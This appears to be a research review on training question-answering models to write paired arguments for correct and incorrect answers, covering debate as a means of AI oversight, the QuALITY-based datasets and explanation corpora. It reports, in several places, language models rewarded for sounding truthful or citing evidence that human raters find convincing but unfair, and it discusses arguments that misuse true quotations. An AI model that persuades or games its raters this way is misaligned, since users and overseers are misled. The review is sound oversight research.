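# Training question-answering systems to explain both right and wrong candidate answers

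## Why a system would give reasons for more than one answer

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language, often together with a document, and returns an answer. Most such systems are now large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Their mistakes read as smoothly as their correct answers, so someone who asks about a long report they have not read, or a technical one they could not follow, has no easy way to tell whether the answer is correct. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at New York University, proposed training the system to argue for two competing answers, one correct and one incorrect, with quotations from the source supporting each, and letting the user decide between them.

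### A wrong answer with good reasons

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory receives a freezer that was shipped on its side. A technician uploads the 60-page manual to a question-answering system and asks how long the freezer must stand upright before she switches it on. The system answers "four hours". The manual does contain the sentence "Let the unit stand for four hours before first use", but it is on page 7, under the heading "Units delivered upright". The rule on page 41, for a unit that has lain on its side, is 24 hours.

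If the technician asks for reasons, the system can explain that oil has to drain back into the compressor and quote the sentence on page 7 of the manual that gives a period of four hours. These reasons are true but incomplete. They would not lead her to page 41, and they may make her surer of the wrong answer.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this problem in a language model trained to search the web and cite the pages it used. Citations help because judging whether a source supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. But they also make an answer look authoritative, and the training rewarded the model for references that human raters would find convincing, even if those references gave an unfair picture of the evidence. For example, the model answered one question about wishes by stating that a person can make a wish come true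 by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

The problem is more general because developers commonly tune language models on human ratings of their outputs. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

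*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 participants in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. Participants relied less on incorrect responses when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Giving arguments for two different answers might have a similar effect, since those arguments always contradict each other, while a single explanation contradicts itself only by accident. But the arguments would conflict even when the system's own answer was right, so they may also make readers rely less on correct answers.

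Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations rarely improve decisions because an explanation helps only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer. Their clearest example is a maze, where finding a way through takes a long search but anyone can quickly check a highlighted path. In most tasks, an explanation doesn't make the answer so easy to check. It can still raise accuracy by making the person trust the system more, if the system is better than the person at the task. If the system is worse, the extra trust lowers accuracy.

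Fok and Weld note that even in the maze, a highlighted path that runs into a wall does not show that no other path exists. The freezer question has a similar gap. The technician can confirm that the quotation from page 7 is genuine, but she can't tell from it whether another page overrides it. An advocate for "24 hours" would have good reason to quote such a page.

A more general reason to include a rival answer is that "why P?" usually means "why P, rather than Q?". In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) take this point from research on human explanation. The draining oil explains why the technician should wait rather than start the freezer at once, but not why she should wait four hours rather than 24.

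### The proposal and its vocabulary

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) proposed that a system explain more than one answer, with evidence for each, and let the user weigh them. They modeled this on courtrooms and political debates, where people settle hard questions by hearing opposing sides. They also cite Liao, Gruen and Miller, who found that users want to know how a model rules answers out, while most explanations cover only the answer it selected.

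Parrish and colleagues expected the approach to be most useful where people cannot easily establish the truth themselves, such as in dense technical text that takes expert knowledge, or long text where a reader could find the answer but would need a lot of time. Their study used long texts. They did not train a model, but had people write the arguments as a start on a dataset for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples of the wanted behaviour). In their first tests, the arguments did not make readers more accurate.

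In the freezer question, "24 hours" and "four hours" are the *options*, or candidate answers. "Four hours" is a *distractor*, an incorrect option included because it is tempting. An *explanation* is any text that gives reasons for or against an option. An *argument* is an explanation meant to show that an assigned option is correct, even if it is not. The short passages it quotes as evidence are *snippets*. The argument for four hours would quote page 7 and the argument for 24 hours would quote page 41; together they are *paired explanations*. A *refutation* gives reasons why an option is wrong, for instance by pointing out the heading above the sentence on page 7.

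The *judge* is the person or model that reads the explanations and decides, in this case the technician. In a *debate*, two advocates argue for opposing options before the judge, in one or more turns. In a *consultancy*, the judge hears from a single adviser, who argues for one option, which may be wrong. Michael and colleagues assigned their adviser the wrong answer half of the time. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to see what the opponent adds. In a one-turn debate, the advocates cannot answer each other. The judge then reads text in the same form as two consultancies side by side, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes.

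### The assumption behind debate

Parrish and colleagues trace their approach to *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who wanted to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In their game, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent does best by telling the truth, because a lie gives its opponent an easy win. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

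"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob argue before a judge about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey every destination, because each side gains by pointing out hidden flaws in the other's argument.

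Irving and colleagues add an analogy from complexity theory to show how far a weak judge might get. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question q. Working alone, H can settle only the questions in the class P. If one agent may supply a statement x for H to check, the answer is yes whenever

∃x. H(q, x),

that is, whenever some x exists that H accepts. This reaches NP, the questions whose answers are quick to check though perhaps slow to find. Now let an opponent respond with y. The first agent wins only if

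∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y),

so x has to survive every possible reply. Further turns add further quantifiers. With polynomially many turns, perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An explanation of one answer resembles x with no y. Independently written paired explanations fall somewhere in between, since there is an opponent but it composes its y without having seen x.

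In the longer game, for example, Alice might state how many primes there are up to some enormous number and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must also be false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until the dispute is about a single number that the judge can test. This works only if Bob can tell which half to name. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater breaks a claim into many subclaims so that only one is wrong and finding it is computationally infeasible for both sides. The paper's protocol aims to mitigate this by having the opponent estimate probabilities for the subclaims instead of solving them.

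Irving and colleagues reported only one experiment, which used images and no language. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two search programs, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to it. The honest player won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and on 74.4% without that commitment. The result favours the assumption and suggests that fixing each side's claim beforehand helps, as assigned options do. However, prose can contain false statements, whereas the players could only reveal true pixels. Human judges also suffer from belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried that no rebuttal might persuade a person to give up a falsehood they already believed, and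 suggested that majority votes among several judges or training for judges might help.

Parrish and colleagues changed the debate scheme considerably. Irving and colleagues meant debate for training, after which the system could simply answer, whereas Parrish and colleagues showed the arguments to the user. The 2018 agents may choose which answer to defend, and may both defend the same one, but a model that learns from paired explanations must argue for whichever option it is given. With only a single turn, neither side rebuts the other. The proposal therefore needs a claim related to the 2018 one, that a good argument for a true answer convinces a reader more than a good argument for a false one when the two appear side by side.

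### Persuasive, correct and faithful

An explanation is persuasive if readers tend to believe it. It is correct if its reasons are sound and the answer they support is right. It is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the model's answer. People often treat these as the same thing. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that warns against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for the right answer, which can be independent of how the model decides.

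If the sentence on page 7 actually led the system to output "four hours", an explanation that quotes it is faithful and probably persuasive, but it supports a wrong answer. An argument for 24 hours from the same system would be correct, but it could not be a faithful account of the system's answer, because the system answered "four hours".

Unfaithful explanations can still be useful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words that mattered to its decision, but actually highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the system works, but they help users make better decisions because they look more sensible when the system is right. Paired explanations depend on a similar correlation between looking convincing and being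 right, rather than on faithfulness, which Fok and Weld call "largely irrelevant" to whether an explanation improves a decision. This is fortunate because *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

Faithfulness still matters if readers take an argument for an answer as an account of how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. They write that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. In their article on social attribution, they go further and call the pursuit of persuasiveness in AI explanations an ethical issue, because the reader wants to understand a decision, not to be persuaded of it. This objection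 applies strongly to a model that learns to argue for false answers. Parrish and colleagues reply that question-answering models already produce false and misleading text, which could do more harm when users haven't been told that the explanations may be wrong. Telling users that one of two arguments supports a wrong answer at least gives them that warning.

### What has to hold for the proposal to work

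The proposal depends on four conditions, and the sections that follow take them in this order.

1. Researchers can collect suitable data. They need arguments for wrong options that are good enough to tempt a careful reader, along with arguments for right options that make proper use of the evidence.

2. A model can learn from those data. It has to argue for an assigned option, including a false one, and support the argument with passages that really are in the source.

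3. The true side comes out more convincing. Better training cannot be relied on to secure this, because a model that improves at arguing may improve just as much on behalf of the distractor.

4. Readers then decide better, and trust the system when they should. A reader who becomes suspicious of everything will accept fewer wrong answers but will also turn down more right ones, so accuracy and trust need separate measurement. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, describe the aim as "justified trust". The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on AI debates with a human moderator, hopes for more: that whenever people rely on an answer, a person has fully understood why it is correct, with little deference to the model.

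## Collecting arguments for a right and a wrong answer from human writers

People seldom write careful defences of answers they think are wrong, so Parrish and colleagues paid freelancers to do it. Each writer read a long story and a set of questions about it. For each question, the researchers assigned the writer one of two answers to argue for. Language models of the time could not have done this well. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had tested several on texts of the same length in *QuALITY*, and the best model answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.5% for a majority vote of three people.

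### Choosing the questions

The questions came from a draft of QuALITY, the dataset that Pang and colleagues built for those tests. It contains multiple-choice questions about English texts, most of them science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Parrish and colleagues say the texts are usually about 5,000 words long, and Pang and colleagues report an average of 5,159 tokens, counting punctuation marks. Texts this long suit the purpose because they take so long to read. The readers who checked the questions spent 50 to 60 minutes on one passage and its 20 questions.

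Pang and colleagues hired 22 question writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each passage, and each wrote ten questions with four options. Two groups of readers then tested every question. Five readers had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more seconds to answer. Three to five others read the whole passage without a time limit, answered the question, said whether it had a single best answer, and picked the best distractor from the remaining options. The researchers kept a question if most readers agreed on the answer and most judged it answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. Pang and colleagues labelled about half the questions hard because most of the timed readers missed them.

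### Choosing the wrong answer

Each question in QuALITY has three incorrect options, and Parrish and colleagues used the readers' votes to find the one that a writer could best defend. An incorrect option qualified if at least three of the five timed readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor. In about half of the examples, the option met both rules. They discarded questions for which no option met either rule.

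The timed vote finds answers that look right to someone in a hurry, while the untimed vote finds answers that still tempt someone who knows the story. The untimed vote is a weak filter, because if three readers picked among the three wrong options at random, at least two would agree 78% of the time. The real votes were noisy but better than random. Pang and colleagues report a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the untimed vote seems to have found some good distractors. The people who later judged the arguments were slightly less accurate on questions where only the untimed readers had picked the distractor. The same was true of judges who saw no arguments, so better-written arguments are unlikely to be the reason.

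A record in the Hugging Face copy of QuALITY shows how the rules would apply to one question. The question asks what makes Gubelin, an official in a story about a retiring space pilot, an outlier in his time. The correct option is that he still wears glasses and values objects like gold watches. Another option is that his mind is still active and he values hard work. Only one of the five timed readers chose it, so it fails the first rule. Two of the three untimed readers named it the best distractor, so it passes the second. The question's writer had marked this option as correct, but the readers' votes overruled the writer. One untimed reader marked the question as having two or more equally correct answers.

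### Hiring and paying the writers

Parrish and colleagues advertised for writers on Upwork, a freelancing site, and received 112 applications. They invited 26 applicants to a qualification task, and 24 completed it for $36 each. Applicants studied a passage with ten example arguments and notes on how each one worked, then read a new passage and wrote ten arguments for it. Two researchers rated every submission on how convincing the arguments were, how useful the snippets were, and how closely someone would have to read an argument to choose or rule out an answer. They adjusted for differences between the two raters and hired the top 14.

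Each of the 14 writers worked on up to 26 passages, with 11 to 15 questions per passage. For every question, the writer defended one of two options, and each writer's assigned option was correct about half the time. Arguments could be up to 500 characters long, or roughly 85 words. The writer also had to highlight one to three snippets in the passage, each of at most 250 characters. These limits were meant to let judges read everything in the short time they had. Writers referred to their snippets in a uniform way, as "#1" or "(1)", because the researchers hoped to train a language model to produce arguments in the same form.

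The writers did not learn which option was correct until they received feedback. They had read the story, so they could probably tell in most cases. But on a doubtful question, a writer could defend the wrong option while believing it was correct.

Five judges read the arguments on each question and chose an answer. When a judge chose an answer that a writer had defended, the writer earned $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was incorrect. Incorrect answers paid more because they are harder to defend convincingly. Between rounds, writers could see how many judges each of their arguments had persuaded.

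Writers therefore had a strong reason to make false arguments tempting, as the proposal requires. But the bonus rewarded writers on both sides only for persuasion. A writer defending a correct answer gained nothing from better evidence unless it persuaded the judge, who had only 60 to 120 seconds to look at the passage and everything else.

Parrish and colleagues later used QuALITY's records to identify and remove ambiguous questions, which reduced the average from 14.2 questions per passage to 13.3. They also held back arguments on passages in QuALITY's non-public test set. The released dataset contains 2,944 arguments (1,472 pairs) on 112 passages. Half the arguments are for correct options, and each argument has an average of 2.4 snippets.

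### How true quotations support a false answer

One of the pairs is about the same story as the Gubelin question, *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963). Seymour "Si" Pond, the last trained space pilot, retires at thirty after six voyages. His superiors give him a banquet and a gold watch. He goes to celebrate at the Kudos Room, an expensive hotel bar, where a woman called Natalie recognises him.

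The question is what showed Si's humility. The correct option is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, and the incorrect one is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet.

The writer who defended the banquet used three snippets. In the first, Si's superiors think he owns too few shares to retire on, but he "didn't have their standards". In the second, he decides that a limited income is better than two or three more trips. In the third, he would have preferred "something a bit more tangible in the way of reward" than a watch. The writer concluded that Si doesn't care for symbols of prestige and wants only enough money for life's necessities.

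All three quotations are genuine, but the third stops mid-sentence. Reynolds continues with "such as a few shares of Variable Basic to add to his portfolio", so Si wanted stock. The full sentence has about 224 characters and would have fitted within the length limit. Si accepts a smaller income because he dreads "space cafard", a madness that threatens pilots on long solitary flights, but the first two snippets leave this out. During the speeches at the banquet he is "grinning inwardly" because his superiors can no longer make him fly. Before going to the bar he pins on his pilot's badge, reflecting that "a bit of prestige didn't hurt you". Reynolds uses the word "quaintness" to describe the watch.

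A judge could have found the missing half of the sentence quickly, because clicking on a snippet scrolled to its place in the passage. The other omissions were harder to notice because they were in different paragraphs and nothing in the snippets pointed to them.

The argument for the correct option has a similar fault. Its writer claims that Si seems taken aback when Natalie recognises him as a famous pilot, and quotes a line in which he is "disconcerted by the sudden reversal". But "reversal" refers to the change in Natalie's manner. A moment earlier she had coldly remarked that the bar was supposed to be exclusive. The writer also missed a better line. When Natalie calls him a veteran of six runs to the planets, Si replies "modestly" that two of them were only to the Moon.

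The copy of the story on Hugging Face ends during the conversation at the bar. In the full version, Natalie is an operative hired to make Si lose his savings so that he has to fly again. The writer arguing for the correct answer describes her as star-struck, which is a fair reading of the shortened text but not of the whole story. Answers in this dataset are judged correct based on the passage that the readers saw.

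### What a pair costs

Parrish and colleagues paid writers $18 per passage plus an average bonus of $7.43. Each writer produced an average of 14.2 arguments per passage, so each argument cost about $1.79 and each pair about $3.58. Including discarded questions, writers' pay for the released pairs came to around $5,600. At the same rates, 50,000 pairs would cost about $179,000, or $191,000 if the same share of questions later turned out to be ambiguous.

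Judging adds to the cost of writing, because the bonuses depend on five judges per question. At the main experiment's rates of $0.15 per task and $0.40 per correct answer, judges with 65% accuracy would add about $2 per pair. A larger problem is that QuALITY has only 6,737 questions. Using all three wrong options for every question would give about 20,000 pairs, many with distractors that fooled nobody. Most of the 50,000 pairs would therefore need new questions, and Pang and colleagues put the cost of a question at $9.10, including those they discarded.

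| Expense for 50,000 pairs | Rate | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing both arguments | $3.58 per pair | $179,000 |
| Five judgements per question | $2.05 per pair | $103,000 |
| 43,263 new questions | $9.10 per question | $394,000 |
| All three | | $675,000 |

The total assumes that every question has a suitable distractor, so it is probably too low. The writing would also take about 7,000 hours, at Parrish and colleagues' estimate of one hour per passage. Fourteen writers would each need about three months of full-time work.

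### Adding counter-arguments

The writers of the first dataset worked independently, so they could argue against the rival answer but couldn't respond to another writer's argument for it. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was one reason the arguments misled some judges, and for their follow-up study they hired new writers to add a second turn.

These writers saw the passage, both options, and the existing arguments with their snippets. For each question, they wrote a counter-argument to one of the two arguments. The instructions were to respond to that argument, not just make a separate case for the other option. Adding snippets was optional. They worked in two rounds, with feedback on every question in between.

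In one example, the question is what mainly concerns an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. In the first turn, both writers quote the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased. The writer for the incorrect side adds that the masters are probably bounty hunters. The counter-argument for the correct side is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That settles the matter if true, but no snippet can prove an absence, so the judge has to search for a mention or take the writer's word. The counter-argument for the incorrect side is that the truthful argument is "deceptive" because it omits the masters' ill intent. A model trained on such examples would learn to accuse an honest opponent of deception.

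Parrish and colleagues give two figures for the number of writers. In the main text, they report that they received 32 proposals, selected 15 people for a paid qualification task, and invited the best ten to take part. In an appendix, they report that one of the 15 declined, the other 14 completed the task, and they hired 12. Both figures could be right if two of the writers hired never took part, but Parrish and colleagues do not say so.

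The qualification task consisted of 15 counter-arguments on one passage. Two graders scored each one from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

| Score | How convincing it is | What the snippets do | Whether it answers the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absurd and easy to dismiss | Weaken the case | No |
| 2 | Possible but unlikely | Have no bearing on the case | A little, but unclearly |
| 3 | Fairly convincing to someone with limited information | Stay on topic but add nothing useful | Clearly, but with only a vague criticism |
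| 4 | Convincing even to someone who sees the passage | Give some support | Clearly, with a specific flaw but no evidence |
| 5 | Strongly convincing even beside the passage and the other argument | Add useful support | Clearly, with a specific flaw and evidence for it |

Every writer hired averaged at least 3.3, and the overall average was 3.9. The rubric rewards evidence and engagement with the opponent but has no criterion for honesty, so a counter-argument that misused a quotation could score 5 if the graders still found it convincing.

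The bonus scheme improved on the first study by counting only the judges' final answers, which they gave after up to five minutes with the passage. Writers were therefore less likely to earn a bonus if their argument failed when checked. For each of three judges they persuaded, writers earned $0.20 if they were defending the correct option and $0.75 if they were defending the incorrect one. An abstention counted as a success for the incorrect side, so those writers could also earn money just by creating doubt.

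Bonuses averaged $7.20 per passage on top of the same $18 base. With 10 to 14 questions per passage, each counter-argument cost $1.80 to $2.52. Adding one for each side would raise the cost of 50,000 pairs by $180,000 to $252,000, not including the cost of judging.

Four of the researchers later rated every argument and counter-argument on four randomly chosen passages, with two raters per passage. On a 10-point scale, arguments averaged 7.5 for correct options and 7.2 for incorrect ones, while counter-arguments averaged 7.9 on the correct side and 7.1 on the incorrect side. These gaps are small, given that the two raters typically differed by between one and two points. The raters also judged that 90% of the counter-arguments on the correct side, and 85% on the incorrect side, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

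### Ambiguous questions

Some "wrong" answers in these datasets are defensible. After reading the four passages, Parrish and colleagues divided the questions into two broad classes. On factual questions, one option was clearly right and the other false. Writers defending the right answer pointed to facts, while those defending the false one took facts out of context or lied. On questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, both options could be correct, with one better or more complete. The question about Si's humility is close to the second class.

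The selection process may favour ambiguous questions. Pang and colleagues paid their writers a bonus for questions that timed readers got wrong, and one way to write such a question is to make two answers nearly right. The distractor rules then pick the wrong option that most attracted readers. Pang and colleagues checked for ambiguity, but a question could pass even if a minority of readers objected. Individual readers judged hard questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, against 95.1% for easy ones. That difference is slight, so the checks seem to have contained most of the problem, but they did not remove it. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark for models that read long texts, uses 202 questions from QuALITY, and its developers had to correct or delete questions with annotation errors.

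Ambiguous questions harm both uses of the data. A judge who chooses a defensible distractor counts as misled even though they have only read the story differently. A model trained to defend such an answer learns to argue for a reasonable interpretation rather than to make a false claim look true. Future datasets could label factual and interpretive questions separately, or keep only questions on which all untimed readers agree.

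### Weak arguments

If the false arguments are weak, judges will do well for the wrong reason, and the results will not carry over to a more persuasive system. The ratings above offer limited reassurance, because raters scored each argument by whether they could think of a better one for the same option. The average of 7.2 for incorrect options therefore means that the writers came fairly close to the best argument available, even if that argument was poor. Parrish and colleagues chose this definition to avoid penalising writers for defending the harder side. They note that on factual questions, the writer for the incorrect option was at a strong disadvantage.

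Arguments for correct options may be weak too, because the format leaves little room for evidence. Three snippets hold at most 750 characters, or roughly 130 words. Untimed readers said that 81.3% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, and that 26.1% needed a third of the passage or more. Those ratings were noisy, but an experiment with models also suggests that short excerpts leave out useful context. Pang and colleagues used the correct answer to select up to 300 words of relevant sentences, and gave models only those. The best model scored 78.3%, about 15 points below people who had read the whole passage. *L-Eval* reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved from extracted paragraphs, but a paragraph is often longer than a snippet. The limit may hurt arguments for correct options more, since one misleading line can be enough to make a wrong option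 plausible.

### Clues in length and wording

A judge might also spot the correct side from how an argument is written, without weighing its reasons. A model trained on the data could learn to write true and false arguments in different styles. Training the model to be persuasive might then remove the difference, and readers who had relied on it could no longer use it to tell which argument was true.

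Length does not appear to be such a clue. Parrish and colleagues found no significant difference in length between arguments for correct and incorrect options. Judges slightly preferred longer arguments, however. Ten extra words raised an option's chance of selection by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with judges who saw only the passage. Each additional snippet raised it by 4.2 points, or 2.8 when judges saw the snippets without the arguments. Since arguments for both sides were of similar length, this preference gave neither an advantage overall, but a model rewarded for convincing judges could exploit it by filling the available space and always quoting three snippets.

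Wording gave no obvious clue either. The most common words in correct arguments were the same no matter how many of the three judges had chosen those arguments. These words were "earth", "time", "people", "ship" and "planet", as one would expect with science fiction. Parrish and colleagues also compared correct with incorrect arguments, and effective with ineffective ones, using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs in one group of texts than its overall frequency would predict. They found no clear pattern.

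These checks covered only single words and common two-word phrases, so they could have missed subtler signs, such as a tendency to hedge when defending a false answer. A stricter test would train a classifier to pick the correct argument without showing it the passage. Pang and colleagues ran a comparable test on the questions. Given only a question and its four options, their best model chose correctly 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The question and options therefore contain some information about the answer, even without an argument. It is uncertain how much of this information remains with two options, because the distractor rules remove the wrong answers that are easiest to dismiss.

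## Existing explanation datasets and pairs written by models

Parrish and colleagues' 1,472 pairs are a small training set compared with other researchers' explanation datasets, one of which covers about 569,000 items. But almost all the explanations in those datasets either support the correct answer or describe what is wrong with the other answers. Anyone who wants many arguments for wrong answers will probably have to generate them with a language model.

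### Justifying, refuting and arguing

CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The correct answer is "air", and the wrong options are "outside", "park", "roof" and "tree".

A *justification* supports the correct answer: "Players throw a frisbee to one another, so during a game it spends most of its time in the air." A model trained on justifications learns to support the answer marked as correct. When the system is in use, nobody marks the correct answer, so the model supports whichever answer the system has picked, even if it is wrong.

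A refutation of "tree" might read, "A frisbee lands in a tree after a bad throw, and the game stops until someone gets it down." Training on refutations teaches a model to find fault with options it judges wrong. In the freezer example, the technician would at least learn that the system had considered 24 hours. But a system that prefers "four hours" would be refuting 24 hours, the correct answer.

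An argument for "park" might read: "Frisbee needs open ground with few obstacles, and for most people the nearest such place is a park. If a game is going on, look there." A model trained on arguments for both correct and incorrect options learns to make the best case for the option it is given. Only this training prepares it to argue for an answer the system did not choose.

### Datasets that explain the correct answer

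*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset of explanations collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw a CommonsenseQA question, its options and the correct answer. They highlighted the words in the question that supported this answer and wrote a short explanation of why it was the most appropriate. For a question about a frisbee, the explanation was "A frisbee floats on air." The first version covers 8,560 questions with three options each, and the second covers 10,962 with five.

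Only one worker explained each question in CoS-E, and the online form was supposed to reject explanations shorter than four words. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, reports that the four-word sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" appears 529 times in the second version. Another 134 explanations read "health complications", which the form should have rejected, and 522 are variants of "this word is the most relevant". Together these make up about 11% of the dataset. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) uses the first version in its experiments because its explanations are better. Rajani and colleagues found that workers sometimes explained the answer by eliminating the other options, so CoS-E also contains some refutations by accident.

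The largest of these datasets is e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). Each item has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. According to *NILE* (2020), annotators highlighted words that could explain the correct label and then used them to write an explanation. Each training item has one explanation, and each development or test item has three (*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, 2023). For "A man is playing the guitar" and "A man is asleep", an annotator might write that nobody plays the guitar in his sleep. This also rules out the other two labels, but it does not show why someone might choose one of them. Some explanations merely repeat one of the sentences in full. *NILE* removed these from the training items, which left about 532,000 of 549,339.

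*MedMCQA* (2022) is a medical dataset of this type, with questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and an explanation of each solution. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that MedMCQA has over 194,000 questions and describes its explanations as an expert's account of the correct answer.

### ECQA and its refutations

In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) went back to the 10,962 questions in the second version of CoS-E and had annotators write new explanations. The resulting dataset, ECQA, also covers the incorrect options. For a question with correct answer *a* and a list *I* of incorrect options, the annotator writes a set of short statements, each confined to one fact:

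S = S⁺ ∪ S⁻

The statements in S⁺, called positive properties, justify *a*. Those in S⁻, called negative properties, refute the options in *I*. The set should be minimal, meaning that removing any one statement might leave *a* without a justification or some option in *I* without a refutation. The annotator then combines the statements into a paragraph, the "free-flow" explanation.

For the frisbee question, the positive property is that a frisbee is a disc designed for skimming through the air. Two of the negative properties are that a frisbee is on a roof or in a tree only after play. The other two are that a frisbee can be outside, or in a park, even when nobody is playing. These last two are poor refutations because they show only that a frisbee in a park may not be in play, while a frisbee in play may well be in the air above a park. The annotators marked 32 questions as ambiguous, and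 this one, which Aggarwal and colleagues use as their main example, arguably belongs with them.

A private firm's own staff did the annotation. The annotators saw each question with its topic, all five options and the correct answer, and had to write at least one property for every option. Questions on the same topic went to the same annotator, which saved time and avoided contradictory statements. A separate team at the firm checked the work, and the researchers also made random checks. The average question has 2.05 positive and 4.26 negative properties of about ten words each. The free-flow explanations average 50 words, compared with seven in CoS-E.

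Three people then judged samples of 100 questions each. They gave full marks to 83% of the positive sets but only 67% of the negative ones, so even paid specialists found refutation harder. Three other judges compared ECQA with CoS-E on 100 questions:

| Criterion | ECQA better | CoS-E better | Both good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all the necessary information | 79.0% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 7.0% |
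| Refutes the other options | 84.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Contains nothing redundant | 76.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Overall quality | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.0% |

*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites later research in which people also preferred ECQA. The comparison on refutation is unfair to CoS-E, whose writers only had to explain the correct answer. It matters more that ECQA's refutations were also bad in about one judgement in seven. One question asks what people do early in the day, and the annotator refuted "skydive" by calling it "an irrelevant answer". Another asks what Sally did when she spent money on fresh and frozen purchases at a store. The annotator dismissed every option except "buy food" as unrelated to spending money to buy something, although one of those options was "get things". A model could learn from these examples to dismiss an option without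 giving a reason.

### Other datasets that cover wrong options

*SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) has 11,997 items built around statements that defy common sense, such as "John put an elephant into the fridge". Three workers each wrote a reason why the statement makes no sense. Two of them had explicit instructions not to justify the statement, whereas a writer of paired explanations would have to justify it. The dataset also includes deliberately bad reasons, such as "An elephant cannot eat a fridge", but these are weak support for the correct verdict and don't make a good case for the wrong one.

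*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) introduces RULE, a dataset built from logic questions in graduate admission examinations. For each of the four options in 1,200 questions, a worker wrote one sentence on why to choose or reject it. The workers knew which option was correct, so the sentences for incorrect options are refutations.

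Medical examinations offer longer explanations, but these cover the options less evenly. *MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) uses 622 cases from the Spanish examination for medical residents, with comments by volunteer doctors. Only 26.7% of the comments cover every option, and 20.5% cover only the correct answer. Some questions ask for the false statement. In one about a kidney disease, the doctor says options 1, 2 and 4 are true and option 3 is false, so 3 is the correct answer. A program that treated every comment on an incorrect option as a refutation would therefore include statements that those options are true.

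*CasiMedicos-Arg* (Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues, 2024) excludes confusing cases of this type and cases without an explanation. The remaining 558 cases contain 2,431 marked places where one statement supports another and 1,106 where one attacks another. One doctor identifies a good distractor without arguing for it, writing that it "might be tempting" to diagnose a fracture of the eye socket with a trapped muscle, but that a trapped muscle can still work.

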